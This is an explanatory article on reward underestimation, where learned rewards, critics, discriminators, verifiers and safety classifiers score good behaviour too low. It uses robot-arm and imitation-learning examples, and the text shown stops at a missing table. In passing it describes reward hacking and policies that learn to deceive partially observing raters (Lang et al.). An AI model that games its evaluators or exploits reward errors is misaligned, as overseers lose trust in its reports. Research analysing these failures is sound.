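# Reward underestimation: when learned rewards, critics and safety classifiers score good behaviour too low

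## What it means for a learned reward to be too low

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a score called the reward, and adjusts so that high rewards come more often. Sometimes a designer can write the reward as a rule, such as the points in a video game. For many practical tasks nobody can, so the reward comes from a second model that learned to judge from examples, or from an automatic check that stands in for a human judge. These rewards are sometimes wrong. When bad behaviour scores too high, the system learns to repeat it, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward underestimation is the opposite error, in which good behaviour scores too low and the system can learn to stop doing it.

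### One robot arm and its scorers

A robot arm learning to lift an object out of a tray follows a *policy*, the rule that turns camera images and joint positions into the next movement. Each attempt has to be marked as a success or a failure, and training can take thousands of attempts, so a *success detector* often does the marking. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes a current one. It takes a written instruction, ten evenly spaced frames of the attempt and the last frame from any other camera, and returns the probability that the arm did the task. When that probability serves as the reward in training, the detector is a *learned reward model*.

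A detector of this kind scores finished attempts. While the arm is still reaching, training needs a prediction of future scores, which comes from a model called the *critic*. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) defines the *return* as the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. The critic's output, the Q-value, estimates the return after a given action. If γ is 0.99 and a certain grip will certainly earn a single reward of 1 ten steps later, the true value of that grip is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

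Other systems use similar scorers. A *discriminator* is a classifier that learns to distinguish an expert's recorded lifts from the arm's own, and its output serves as the reward. A *verifier* marks a language model's answers right or wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors and describes verifiers that compare a final answer with an answer key, run a program against tests, or ask another language model for a verdict. A *safety classifier*, or guardrail model, checks a user's request or a model's reply against a safety policy (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026, *GLiGuard*). The equivalent on the arm would be a filter that halts any movement it classifies as dangerous. Such a filter may play no part in training, but its mistakes still affect behaviour because it determines which actions go ahead. We can call the whole family *learned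 objectives*, though the name is a little loose because some verifiers are hand-written programs.

### Too low compared with what

The yardstick is the *intended reward*: the score the designer would give with full knowledge of what happened. Underestimation means that the learned objective scores behaviour below its intended reward, and overestimation means that it scores behaviour above. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the difference as a "proxy gap",

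Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y),

where x is the situation, y the behaviour, r* the intended reward and r̃ the score that training uses. A positive gap is underestimation. When the scorer has only two answers to give, there are four possible outcomes:

| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| **Good behaviour** (the arm lifts the object) | Correct acceptance | False rejection: underestimation |
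| **Bad behaviour** (the arm drops it) | False acceptance: overestimation | Correct rejection |

The table doesn't show degrees of underestimation. A score of 0.6 for a perfect lift is too low, even though a detector with a cut-off of 0.5 would still pass it. Chen found this kind of underestimate when testing RoboJev on laboratories and robots that were absent from its robot-specific training. Among attempts to which RoboJev gave similar probabilities, the true success rate was often higher than those probabilities. The average calibration error, which includes both overestimates and underestimates, was 0.148 in these tests, compared with 0.032 on a robot model that RoboJev had trained on.

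A critic's estimate can be too low because the detector scores good lifts too low or because the critic predicts those scores poorly. Suppose the detector gives 0.5 to lifts that deserve 1. A critic that predicts the detector's scores perfectly will value the sure grip at about 0.45 instead of 0.90. A critic can also undervalue the grip when the detector is accurate. Both are underestimation by the designer's standard, but retraining the critic fixes only the second error.

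Calling a learned reward too low assumes that somebody can say what the intended reward is. In one of Chen's test sets, a person labelled 200 robot videos from the public and could not give a clear verdict on 65. The intended reward also depends on what the designer wants. Gupta and Joshi point out that if it should reflect valid reasoning, then a correct answer that rests on flawed steps should not pass. Likewise, if the designer wants gentle handling, a crushing grip should score low.

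The *false rejection rate* is the share of good behaviour that a scorer rejects. People easily confuse it with the share of rejected behaviour that was good, and the two can be very different. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, gave a detector called RoboFAC-7B recordings of 30 real failures and 30 real successes. It labelled all the failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures, a false rejection rate of 93%. Its published accuracy was 80.6%, because about 80% of the published test set was failures, and a detector that nearly always outputs "failure" gets those right. At the same rates on that test set, which has 960 failures and 244 successes, only about 19% of the detector's rejections would be mistakes. A reader who mistook that 19% for the false rejection rate would think the detector mildly strict, although it rejects almost everything.

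Robot judges can also score too high. Navasardyan and colleagues informally read through the errors of Gemma-4-31B-it, the strongest open-weight model in their comparison, and found that it tended to count doubtful cases as successes.

### False negatives and false positives

Reward researchers call a false rejection a *false negative*. Gupta and Joshi define its rate as P(r̃ = 0 | r* = 1), the probability of a zero score when the intended score is one. Safety-classifier researchers call the same error a *false positive*. The terms differ because a "positive" is whatever the instrument is built to detect, which is a correct answer for a verifier and danger for a safety classifier. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a false-positive rate on benign requests that contain alarming words, where a lower rate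 means the classifier flags fewer of these requests as unsafe.

A low false-positive rate therefore means less risk of reward hacking in the literature on reward models, but less needless blocking in the literature on safety classifiers. Robotics uses both conventions. Chen calls RoboJev a success detector, while Navasardyan and colleagues call models with the same job failure detectors. The terms *false rejection* (good behaviour judged bad) and *false acceptance* (bad behaviour judged good) avoid this confusion because they mean the same thing in each field.

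### Where the pairing comes from

*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) defines false positive and false negative rewards and tests the effect of each by flipping correct rewards to wrong ones with a chosen probability. It concludes that false positives can significantly hurt learning and that false negatives are "much more tolerable".

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, identified reward under-estimation and over-estimation as opposite failures of two ways of learning a reward. The first method trains a reward model on situations that already have correct scores. The model is dependable near those situations but can greatly over-estimate reward elsewhere. In a lifting task with a simulated arm, it kept predicting high reward after the arm had dropped the object, because the gripper had moved out of the camera's view. The second method trains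 a discriminator to tell the arm's behaviour from expert demonstrations. As the arm improves, the discriminator can come to rely on irrelevant details to distinguish the two, and it ends up giving low reward whatever the arm does. In the same lifting task, it increasingly marked expert successes from outside its training set as failures. Xu and Denil traced both failures to how the arm's own attempts are treated in the training data, and applied the same remedy to both.

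### Why overestimation gets more attention

Optimisation finds overestimates without anyone looking for them. Fujimoto and colleagues start from a known inequality,

E[max(Q + ε)] ≥ max Q,

where the maximum runs over the available actions and ε is the error in each estimate, zero on average. Take two grips that are each worth 0.5, with estimates that are independently 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average. The higher of the two, however, is 0.7 three times in four and 0.3 otherwise, which averages 0.6. Picking the grip that looks better has added 0.1 out of nothing. A critic also learns partly from its own later estimates, so the inflation spreads back to earlier actions.

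Underestimates do not spread in this way, because the policy avoids actions with low estimates. For that reason Fujimoto and colleagues, who designed the standard algorithm TD3, called an underestimation bias "far preferable" to overestimation and had TD3 use the lower of two critics' estimates. Their argument covers how errors spread, but not what happens to a good action that the policy avoids. A robot arm that never tries a grip collects no evidence that its estimate for that grip was wrong.

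Later work mostly agrees with the ranking. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) proves a form of it for best-of-N selection, in which a model draws N answers and a scorer picks one. Let p be the share of answers that are good and α the rate at which the scorer accepts bad ones. If the scorer never rejects a good answer, the chance of ending up with a good one approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

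as N grows. With p at 0.2 and α at 0.1, that is 0.71, however many answers the model draws. False rejections, according to the theorem, only slow the approach to the limit. This neat division depends on taking the errors one at a time. If the scorer also rejects good answers at a rate β, the good answers it accepts shrink from p to p(1 − β), and the limit shrinks with them. At β = 0.5 the ceiling in the example drops from 0.71 to 0.56.

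Experiments also suggest that over-rewarding is worse than under-rewarding. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), on language models that supply their own rewards, finds that over-rewarding does much more damage when the total amount of error is equal. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) argues that it is also the worse error in rewards from vision-language models. But under-rewarding can still do considerable harm. Gupta and Joshi report a code-writing experiment in which the trained model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. When the rates of false rejection and false acceptance added up to 0.7, it scored 16.0 if false rejections dominated (a loss of 4.8 points) and 14.6 if false acceptances did (a loss of 6.2).

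Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, observe that people usually worry about reward errors because of reward hacking. Using a simplified mathematical model, they show that scoring an output too low is often harmless and can even help by steering the policy away from mediocre outputs. They make an exception for outputs that deserve the highest reward.

### Whether the problem is neglected

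Researchers have paid more attention to rewards that are too high than to rewards that are too low. Wang and colleagues' proxy gap can be positive or negative, so it covers both errors, but their survey is about reward hacking, and all four levels of its taxonomy are kinds of exploitation. Gupta and Joshi say that work on verifier errors is scattered across communities that rarely cite one another. They also report that none of the three surveys closest to their own measures how often verifiers err or in which direction.

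Several fields have studied their own version of underestimation, each under a different name. Verifier researchers count false negatives, and imitation learning researchers write about discriminators that overfit. Researchers who work on critics describe "pessimistic underexploration", and those in offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed set of recorded data, describe "over-conservatism". Developers of safety classifiers measure "over-refusal", and the XSTest benchmark was built to test for it. Treating these as one problem is a choice made for this analysis, since no established field covers them all. In each case the score is too low, but the causes differ, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

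Few works handle both directions in one framework. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, do so for human raters who observe only part of what a system did. If G is the true return of an episode and G_obs is the return as it appears to the rater, they define

overestimation error: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation error: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs).

They then compare the policy that looks best to the rater with the policy that is best. Where the two differ, and each is suboptimal by the other's standard, they prove that the policy that looks best must increase overestimation to look good, sacrifice true return while reducing underestimation, or both. (The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.) They illustrate the second case with an assistant that installs a software package, where a successful installation prints no message.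 A suspicious rater takes the silence to mean that the assistant skipped the job, so the assistant learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read. The arm would do something similar if it held every object up to the camera after lifting it, which would take time away from the next lift.

### Underestimation on purpose

Some low scores are deliberate. *Pessimism*, also called conservatism, means intentionally lowering an estimate where there is little evidence. TD3 does this by using the lower of two critics' estimates. Xu and Denil's method sets the predicted reward to zero wherever a second model flags the prediction as unreliable, so on the lifting task the reward disappears as soon as the gripper leaves the camera's view. One of the methods they compared it with takes the lowest prediction from several reward models. Other low scores are unintended, such as RoboJev's underestimates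 for unfamiliar robots and RoboFAC-7B's marking of 28 out of 30 successes as failures.

It is impossible to tell from a single score whether a reward is too low by design or by accident. Suppose a robot arm lifts an object properly just outside the camera's frame. A pessimistic reward gives zero because the evidence is missing, while a poorly trained detector gives zero because the footage is unlike its training data. Either way, the policy receives the same score. The difference shows over many attempts. Deliberate pessimism should increase as evidence gets weaker, and the designer can usually reduce it, whereas accidental underestimation occurs wherever the training data happens to have gaps. Deliberate pessimism still produces individual errors. For example, a method that takes the lower of two critics' estimates does so even when the higher one is right.

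## When a low estimate changes what a system does

A policy chooses by comparing options, so a low score does harm only when it changes which option scores highest. Suppose a robot arm has two grips with true values of 0.9 and 0.8. If its scorer gives them 0.6 and 0.5, the arm still uses the better grip. With scores of 0.7 and 0.8, it uses the worse one, even though those scores are closer to the true values on average.

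### The same error on every option

An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish. If every episode lasts 50 steps and the reward is 0.2 too low on each step, every policy's total is 10 too low. A policy worth 5 appears to be worth −5 and a policy worth 3 appears to be worth −7, so the better policy still ranks higher. With a discount factor γ, an error of c per step over T steps lowers the total by c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which is also the same for every policy.

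A critic can also score actions too low without changing what the system does. Wiewiora proved that adding the same amount to every action's Q-value in a situation leaves the policy unchanged, even if the amount differs between situations. A critic could undervalue every grip on a slippery object by 0.4 and still rank the best one highest.

For language models, training usually combines a reward for good answers with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The best policy under that objective gives answer y to prompt x with a probability proportional to

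π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π_ref is the reference model's probability, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. A lemma from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) restates, shows that two rewards lead to the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal odds, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. The best policy then chooses the better answer 73% of the time. If both rewards fall by 0.5, the figure is still 73%.

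Shrinking all rewards by the same factor is nearly as harmless. A detector that gives 0.5 to lifts that deserve 1, and 0 to failures, has halved every reward without changing which policy is best. In the language-model case, however, the penalty does not shrink with the reward, so halving the rewards of 1 and 0 reduces the better answer's share from 73% to 62%. Smaller differences between rewards can also slow learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives a policy's outputs nearly equal scores, however accurate the model is. If every answer in a group scores zero, the policy can't learn anything from those scores.

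Lowering every score by the same amount does matter if the system compares each score with a fixed threshold. Suppose a safety filter passes any output that scores above 0.5. If all its scores fall by 0.2, it will block every output that used to score between 0.5 and 0.7.

### When the agent can end the episode

Some episodes end early because the robot falls over or reaches its goal, and the usual convention counts all reward after that point as zero. That zero stays fixed even when the learned reward is too low. For example, a robot that earns 0.1 on each of 50 steps gets a total of 5. If the learned reward is 0.2 too low at every step, the robot gets −0.1 per step and −5 in total, so stopping at once, for 0, looks best. This happens whenever the error exceeds 0.1, the true reward per step.

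Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this problem in imitation learning and called it reward bias. There the reward depends on a discriminator's output D, the estimated probability that a step came from the expert. Algorithms turn D into a reward by different formulas:

| Reward formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
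| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All of these formulas give more reward to steps that look more like the expert's. But under log D even a nearly perfect step scores below zero, so the agent can earn more by ending the episode than by imitating the expert. Under −log(1 − D) every step scores above zero, so the agent can earn more by taking longer to finish. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert reaches a goal in two steps, and an agent that doubles back once before finishing earns about 37% more than the expert.

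The reward log D − log(1 − D) can be positive or negative. Kostrikov and colleagues observe that it is mostly negative early in training, because the discriminator easily distinguishes an untrained policy's steps from the expert's. If D is 0.1, the rewards over fifty steps add up to about −110. At this stage, agents therefore commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

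The sign of the reward can have a large effect even when the discriminator has learned nothing. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the always-positive formula gave a reward of 0.69 at every step, whatever the agent did. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it gets into a bad pose. The agent reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations, because staying upright longer increased its total reward.

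Their remedy is to also learn a reward for the time after the episode ends. If that reward is r_end on every later step, ending is worth γ·r_end/(1 − γ) instead of zero. In the walking example, an error that also subtracts 0.2 from every step after the end lowers the value of every policy equally, so walking is again the best choice. On simulated robot-arm tasks, an agent with the always-positive formula failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations, but it learned quickly with the remedy.

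Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the tendency to dawdle *survival bias* and the tendency to stop early *termination bias*. They object that the remedy learns one reward for all endings, so it may not distinguish success from failure. They recommend log D − log(1 − D), which they call a neutral reward function, and test it in small grid worlds. In one of these, opening any of four doors ends the episode but only the red door counts as success. Agents trained with the neutral reward succeeded in 97% of attempts, compared with 93% for log D and 26% for the paper's own version of Kostrikov and colleagues' method. In a world where touching lava also ends the episode, the success rates were 97%, 85% and 76%, respectively. Each figure comes from 60 attempts across three training runs, so the difference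 between 97% and 93% is about two attempts.

Jena and colleagues' neutral reward is the same formula that Kostrikov and colleagues found to be negative early in training. Jena and colleagues assume a perfect discriminator, which gives +R to every expert action and −R to any other, and show that imitating the expert completely then beats stopping short. An untrained agent cannot yet imitate the expert. If it takes the expert's action 30% of the time, it averages −0.4R per step, so ending the episode looks better again. The agents in the grid worlds got past this stage, but agents on longer tasks might not.

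Variable episode length can also hide a bad reward during testing. The documentation for imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and human feedback, warns that reward learning can solve two standard tasks, MountainCar and CartPole, by getting only the sign of the reward right. A reward that is far too low could therefore appear to work well on MountainCar, where success ends the episode, but fail on tasks where a robot has to stay upright. The documentation recommends fixed-length episodes, and by default the library blocks reward-learning methods from training on anything else.

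### Errors that cancel along the way

A constant error per step is a special case of a more general result. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which changes to a reward leave the best policy as it was. Their answer is *potential-based shaping*. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

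F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), gives the proof. The shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best.

Suppose the reward drops by 0.3 when the arm's gripper enters a shadow on part of the tray. If the arm gets the 0.3 back on leaving, the shadow has a potential of −0.3 (ignoring discounting), and every route that ends outside the shadow has the right total. If the arm never gets the 0.3 back, it will avoid the shadow whenever a detour reduces the total by less than 0.3, and it will miss any good grips there. Klassen describes the reverse mistake with a bicycle meant to reach a goal. Each step has a reward of −1, and a designer adds a bonus of 3 for moving towards the goal but no matching penalty for moving away. One step forward and one step back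 now total 1 instead of −2, so the bicycle gets more reward by riding in circles than by reaching the goal.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of addition may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their work by describing all the changes that preserve the best policies.

Shaping needs extra care when episodes can end in different states. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the rewards of an episode that starts in state s₀ and ends after N steps in state s_N:

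shaped return = true return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent cannot change where it starts, but its actions affect where and when it ends. The formula therefore explains why a walking robot might stop at once. With γ at 0.99, subtracting 0.2 per step is the same as giving every state a potential of 20, because 0.99 × 20 − 20 = −0.2. An episode that never ends loses a total of 20, while an episode that ends after one step loses only 0.2. Grześ shows that setting the potential of the final state to zero restores the guarantee. The last step then loses 20, so stopping early no longer reduces the total loss.

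### Errors on one option and not another

A scorer trained on many examples of one grip and few of another may misjudge them by different amounts. Whether this changes which grip the system chooses depends on the *action gap*, the difference in true value between the best action and the alternative. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) uses the standard bound that errors of at most ε can change the preferred action only where the gap is at most 2ε. The factor of two covers the case where the best action scores ε too low and the alternative scores ε too high. If all the errors are underestimates, the alternative cannot score too high, so the preferred action can change only where the gap is at most ε.

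*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that when the gap in value between two actions is small, a system is more likely to confuse them but loses little by choosing the worse one. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) concludes that random errors do serious damage only when the gap is about as large as the errors.

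A simulation by the decision analysts Smith and Winkler fits this conclusion. It has three options whose true values are Δ apart, and estimates with a standard deviation of 1. According to the corrected figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), the chance of choosing the best option is 42% when Δ is 0.2, 73% when it is 1 and 98% when it is 3. A wrong choice loses at least Δ of value, so the average loss is at least 0.12, 0.27 and 0.06 respectively, and it is greatest in the middle case.

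That reassurance about large gaps applies to random errors. A detector that consistently scores one grip 0.6 too low can hide a large advantage. Errors can also build up across steps. *Information-Theoretic Methods* notes that a clearly worse action can look best if it leads to a part of the task where the estimates are strongly biased.

A reward model's average error is a poor guide to whether low estimates have changed what a system does. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) compares a reward model's error on test data with the *regret* of the resulting policy, which is how much less return it gets than the best possible policy. A low enough average error guarantees low regret, but for any fixed level of error, some realistic datasets let a model have that error while the policy still has high regret.

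A calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose grip A is worth 0.5 and grip B is worth 0.9, but the test data contains 99 attempts with A for every attempt with B. A detector that scores A perfectly and gives B zero has an average error of only 0.009, but the arm will choose A every time and lose 0.4. An average error below 0.004 would rule this out, because B's score would then be less than 0.4 too low. If B were ten times rarer, the error would have to be below 0.0004.

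*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* mainly describes the danger as exploitation, where the policy moves towards behaviour that the model scores too high. The calculation shows that an underestimated option can cause the same mismatch. The paper also proves that penalties for straying from a reference policy do not remove the problem. When the model underestimates an option, such a penalty might even worsen the problem, because it keeps the policy close to old behaviour in which that option is rare.

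### Low estimates that confirm themselves

An agent that learns from experience could correct a low estimate by trying the option again, but the low estimate makes it less likely to do so. Denrell and March (2001) named this the *hot stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They showed that learning by repeating what has worked biases an agent against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and new ones.

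A greedy learner always chooses the option with the higher average payoff so far. Suppose option A always pays 0.5, which the learner knows, and option B pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 0.6. When the learner first tries B, it has a 40% chance of getting nothing. B's average is then 0, so the learner chooses A from then on, even though B is the better option.

Many of the others abandon it later. They keep choosing B until its average falls below 0.5, which happens when failures outnumber successes. Let h be the probability that this ever happens. Either the first trial fails, or it succeeds and failures then have to gain two places instead of one, which has probability h². So

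h = 0.4 + 0.6h²,

and the solution that applies is h = 2/3. Two learners in three end up with the worse option permanently. If the learner switches to A whenever the averages are equal, the figure is four in five.

A learner can underestimate an option even if it never stops sampling it completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2020) considers a learner that takes fewer samples of an option that looks bad. The option's payoffs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner samples it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. A bad start therefore counts for more in the final average than a good start, which the ten new samples dilute. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with an average below zero. Denrell proves that the bias is negative whenever better early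 results lead to more sampling. Ideal Bayesian learners, which allow for the size of their samples, have no bias on average, but in his model with normal distributions most of them still underestimate the option.

Starting with more data does not reliably solve the problem. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) reviews proofs that greedy learners still fail with substantial probability after many initial samples. In the paper's own model, a series of users each make several choices and pass on the results. Each user has some reason to explore, but the group still explores too little and can permanently give up on the better option.

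Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove in *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) that pessimistic learners, who deliberately underrate uncertain options, fail about as often as learners who take averages at face value. A small share of optimists, who overrate options they have rarely tried, greatly reduces the whole group's losses because everyone can see what the optimists find out.

These results concern a small number of unrelated options. Greedy learning can work well when trying one option gives information about others and the situations are varied enough. It can also work when there are very many good options, because abandoning one then loses little reward. But connections between options can also mislead the learner. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) constructs cases in which early samples of the other options fit a false model of the task, and the learner stays on a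 "decoy" option permanently.

Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning weakens the bias but also keeps the learner on poor options for longer. If the learner tries B ten times before judging it, the chance of a losing average is about 17%, compared with 40% after one trial. But a bad option would also get ten trials.

### Why overestimates are easier to correct

A learner tests its overestimates by acting on them. Suppose option C gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, so it is worth less than A. A learner whose first trial of C succeeds will overrate it and try it again, but failures will eventually outnumber successes and the learner will give up C. On average, a learner that tries C gives it up after five trials, losing a total of 0.5 compared with choosing A. By contrast, a learner that wrongly abandons B loses 0.1 on every later choice, or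 100 after a thousand choices.

This correction is often downward, because the highest estimate is too high on average, as it was for the two equal grips in the previous section. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name. EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes the paper's example, in which three options are all worth zero, the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, and the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

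The same example also contains an underestimate. The three errors add up to zero on average, so the estimates for the two rejected options must average about −0.42. Using the chosen option will show that it is not worth 0.85, but nobody will learn that the other two are better than they looked unless someone tries them, for instance in a randomised trial of rejected options.

All of this assumes that the reward reflects what actually happened. More trials don't correct an overestimate or an underestimate in the reward itself. A detector that counts dropped objects as successes rewards every new drop. RoboFAC-7B, the detector that rejected nearly every success, would probably keep rejecting most good lifts however often the arm repeated them.

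| Type of error | Effect on behaviour | Does more experience correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward too low by the same amount on every step, episodes of fixed length | The best policy stays the same | No, but the choice is already right |
| The same error when the agent can end the episode | The agent may stop early | No, unless ending also gets a suitable reward |
| Reward model scores one good option too low | The policy chooses a worse option if the error exceeds the gap | No, because each new trial also scores too low |
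| Critic's estimate too low after bad luck | The agent avoids the option | Only if the agent keeps trying it |
| Critic's estimate too high after good luck | The agent tries the option again | Yes, if it observes true outcomes |
| Reward model scores bad behaviour too high | The policy exploits the error | No, because each new trial also scores too high |

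## Discriminators that mark success as failure

When an agent undervalues an option, the low estimate usually persists because the agent stops trying that option. In adversarial imitation learning, where a discriminator's output is the reward, underestimation instead appears when the agent starts to succeed. This happens because training labels every attempt by the agent as a bad example, even one that achieves the same result as the expert.

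### How a discriminator becomes a reward

Ho and Ermon introduced the standard method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in 2016. It needs recordings of an expert but no reward function. For a robot arm learning to lift an object, training repeats four steps:

1. The arm attempts the lift with its current policy, and the attempts go into a store of agent data.
2. The discriminator receives a batch of expert recordings with the label 1 and a batch of the arm's attempts with the label 0.
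3. The discriminator adjusts its output D, the estimated probability that the behaviour came from the expert, to reduce the loss −E_expert[log D] − E_agent[log(1 − D)], where each E is an average over a batch.
4. The arm receives −log(1 − D) as the reward for its attempts and updates its policy to earn more.

The first part of the loss falls when expert recordings get high scores, and the second part falls when the arm's attempts get low ones. With unlimited data, the best output for a behaviour x is

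D(x) = p_E(x) / (p_E(x) + p_A(x)),

where p_E and p_A are the frequencies with which the expert and the agent produce x. If the arm behaves exactly as the expert does, D is 0.5 everywhere and the reward is −log 0.5, or 0.69.

A fall to 0.69 is harmless in itself. Suppose the discriminator's only input is whether the object left the tray. If the expert always lifts the object and the arm lifts it in a fraction p of its attempts, the best output is 1/(1 + p) for a lift and 0 for a failure, so a failure earns no reward.

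| Arm's success rate | D for a lift | Reward for a lift |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 4.62 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 2.40 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The reward for lifting shrinks as the arm improves, but a lift normally still earns more than a failure. The reward collapses when the discriminator's output D for a successful lift drops far below 0.5. At D = 0.01 the reward is 0.01, and if a dropped object also gets D = 0.01, the arm earns no more for lifting the object than for dropping it.

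### Why improvement triggers the collapse

Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trace the collapse to the labels. Early in training the arm nearly always fails, so the label 0 is correct and success reliably identifies the expert. Once the arm succeeds regularly, success no longer distinguishes it from the expert. The discriminator can then reduce its loss only by using something else, such as the lighting in the expert's recordings or an expert habit unrelated to the task.

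Suppose the arm succeeds in half of its attempts. A discriminator that gives 0.9 to every lift and 0.1 to every failure has a loss of 1.31. A discriminator that uses the lighting instead of the lift gives 0.9 to the expert's recordings and 0.1 to everything the arm does, and its loss is 0.21. Training therefore favours the second discriminator, which gives the arm's successful lifts the same low score as its failures.

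Żołna and colleagues call the agent's successful episodes "false negatives" because they are labelled negative in the training data. The discriminator learns from those labels and then falsely rejects good behaviour by giving it a low reward.

### Separation without any success

A discriminator can also separate the two sources almost perfectly while the agent is still bad at the task. Diwan, Urain and colleagues demonstrated this in *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) with Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), an adversarial imitation method that compares short stretches of motion. A simulated humanoid learned to walk from 74 motion-capture clips. They paused the policy after 0.5, 2 or 5 million training samples and retrained the discriminator to distinguish the clips from the humanoid's motions. Its accuracy reached 100% within 75 iterations, and its scores for the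 humanoid's motions quickly fell to zero.

The explanation comes from a theorem that Arjovsky and Bottou proved in 2017 for image generators. If two sets of data do not overlap, a perfect discriminator exists, and its output is flat around both sets. A slightly better step then scores the same as a slightly worse one, so the scores don't indicate how to improve the policy. A stumbling humanoid should score low, so a zero here is not necessarily a false rejection. Flat scores and false rejections also need different remedies, because removing successful episodes from the negative examples doesn't help an agent that has no successful episodes.

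The retraining experiment shows that a discriminator can separate the data perfectly, but not that this ruins ordinary training. All three checkpoints came early in runs that normally lasted 60 million interactions, and the policy normally keeps changing while the discriminator learns. In full runs, AMP imitated walking about as accurately as the method Diwan and colleagues propose, which uses no discriminator. They suggest that the policy's changing motions may keep the discriminator from separating the data perfectly, but they leave the question open.

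Sometimes the lack of overlap has a physical cause. Before a robot can learn from human motion capture, engineers have to convert the recording to the robot's body, and the conversion can leave feet that slide or sink into the floor. No policy can reproduce those errors in a physics simulator, so the discriminator can use them to identify the expert data however well the robot moves. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PDM*, trained a second policy to follow the recordings in simulation, then used its motions as the expert data in place of the converted recordings. On all 12 motion clips they tested, the gap between the discriminator's outputs for expert and agent was smaller than with AMP, but the resulting motion was more accurate than AMP's on only 7.

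Variety in the expert data also mattered. When the second policy acted without randomness, its motions varied so little that the discriminator soon learned to tell them from the agent's. When the second policy had as much randomness as the agent (a standard deviation of 0.05), the discriminator's loss settled near 0.69, the value expected from random guessing. The agent's motion was most accurate when the second policy's standard deviation was 0.03. At 0.1, the second policy always failed its own task.

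Zhang and colleagues also ran a test in which the second policy was rewarded only for resembling the agent. The reward still came to about 0.69, but both policies failed the task. A value near 0.69 therefore means only that the discriminator cannot tell the two policies apart, which also happens when both are equally bad.

### Removing successes from the negative examples

Żołna and colleagues measured the damage from mislabelled successes in BabyAI, a grid world where an agent sees the 7 × 7 cells in front of it and follows written instructions. In the GoToLocal task, the agent has to reach a named object. In PickupLoc, the instruction also gives the object's location, and in PutNextLocal, the agent has to put one object next to another. The discriminator took the instruction and the whole episode as input, and the agent received a reward only when it chose a "done" action. The researchers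 counted a task as solved when the success rate was above 99%.

The baseline was behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions directly. It needed 125,000 demonstrations to solve GoToLocal, 354,000 for PickupLoc and 250,000 for PutNextLocal. With the same demonstrations, GAIL solved none of the three tasks, reaching success rates of 98.7%, 98.2% and 94.9%.

Their diagnostic, *oracle filtering*, uses the true reward to find the agent's successful episodes and remove them from the discriminator's negative examples. The agent never receives the true reward. The table gives percentage success rates with 1/64 and 1/8 of the demonstrations that behavioural cloning needed. Its last row shows a repair that works without the true reward.

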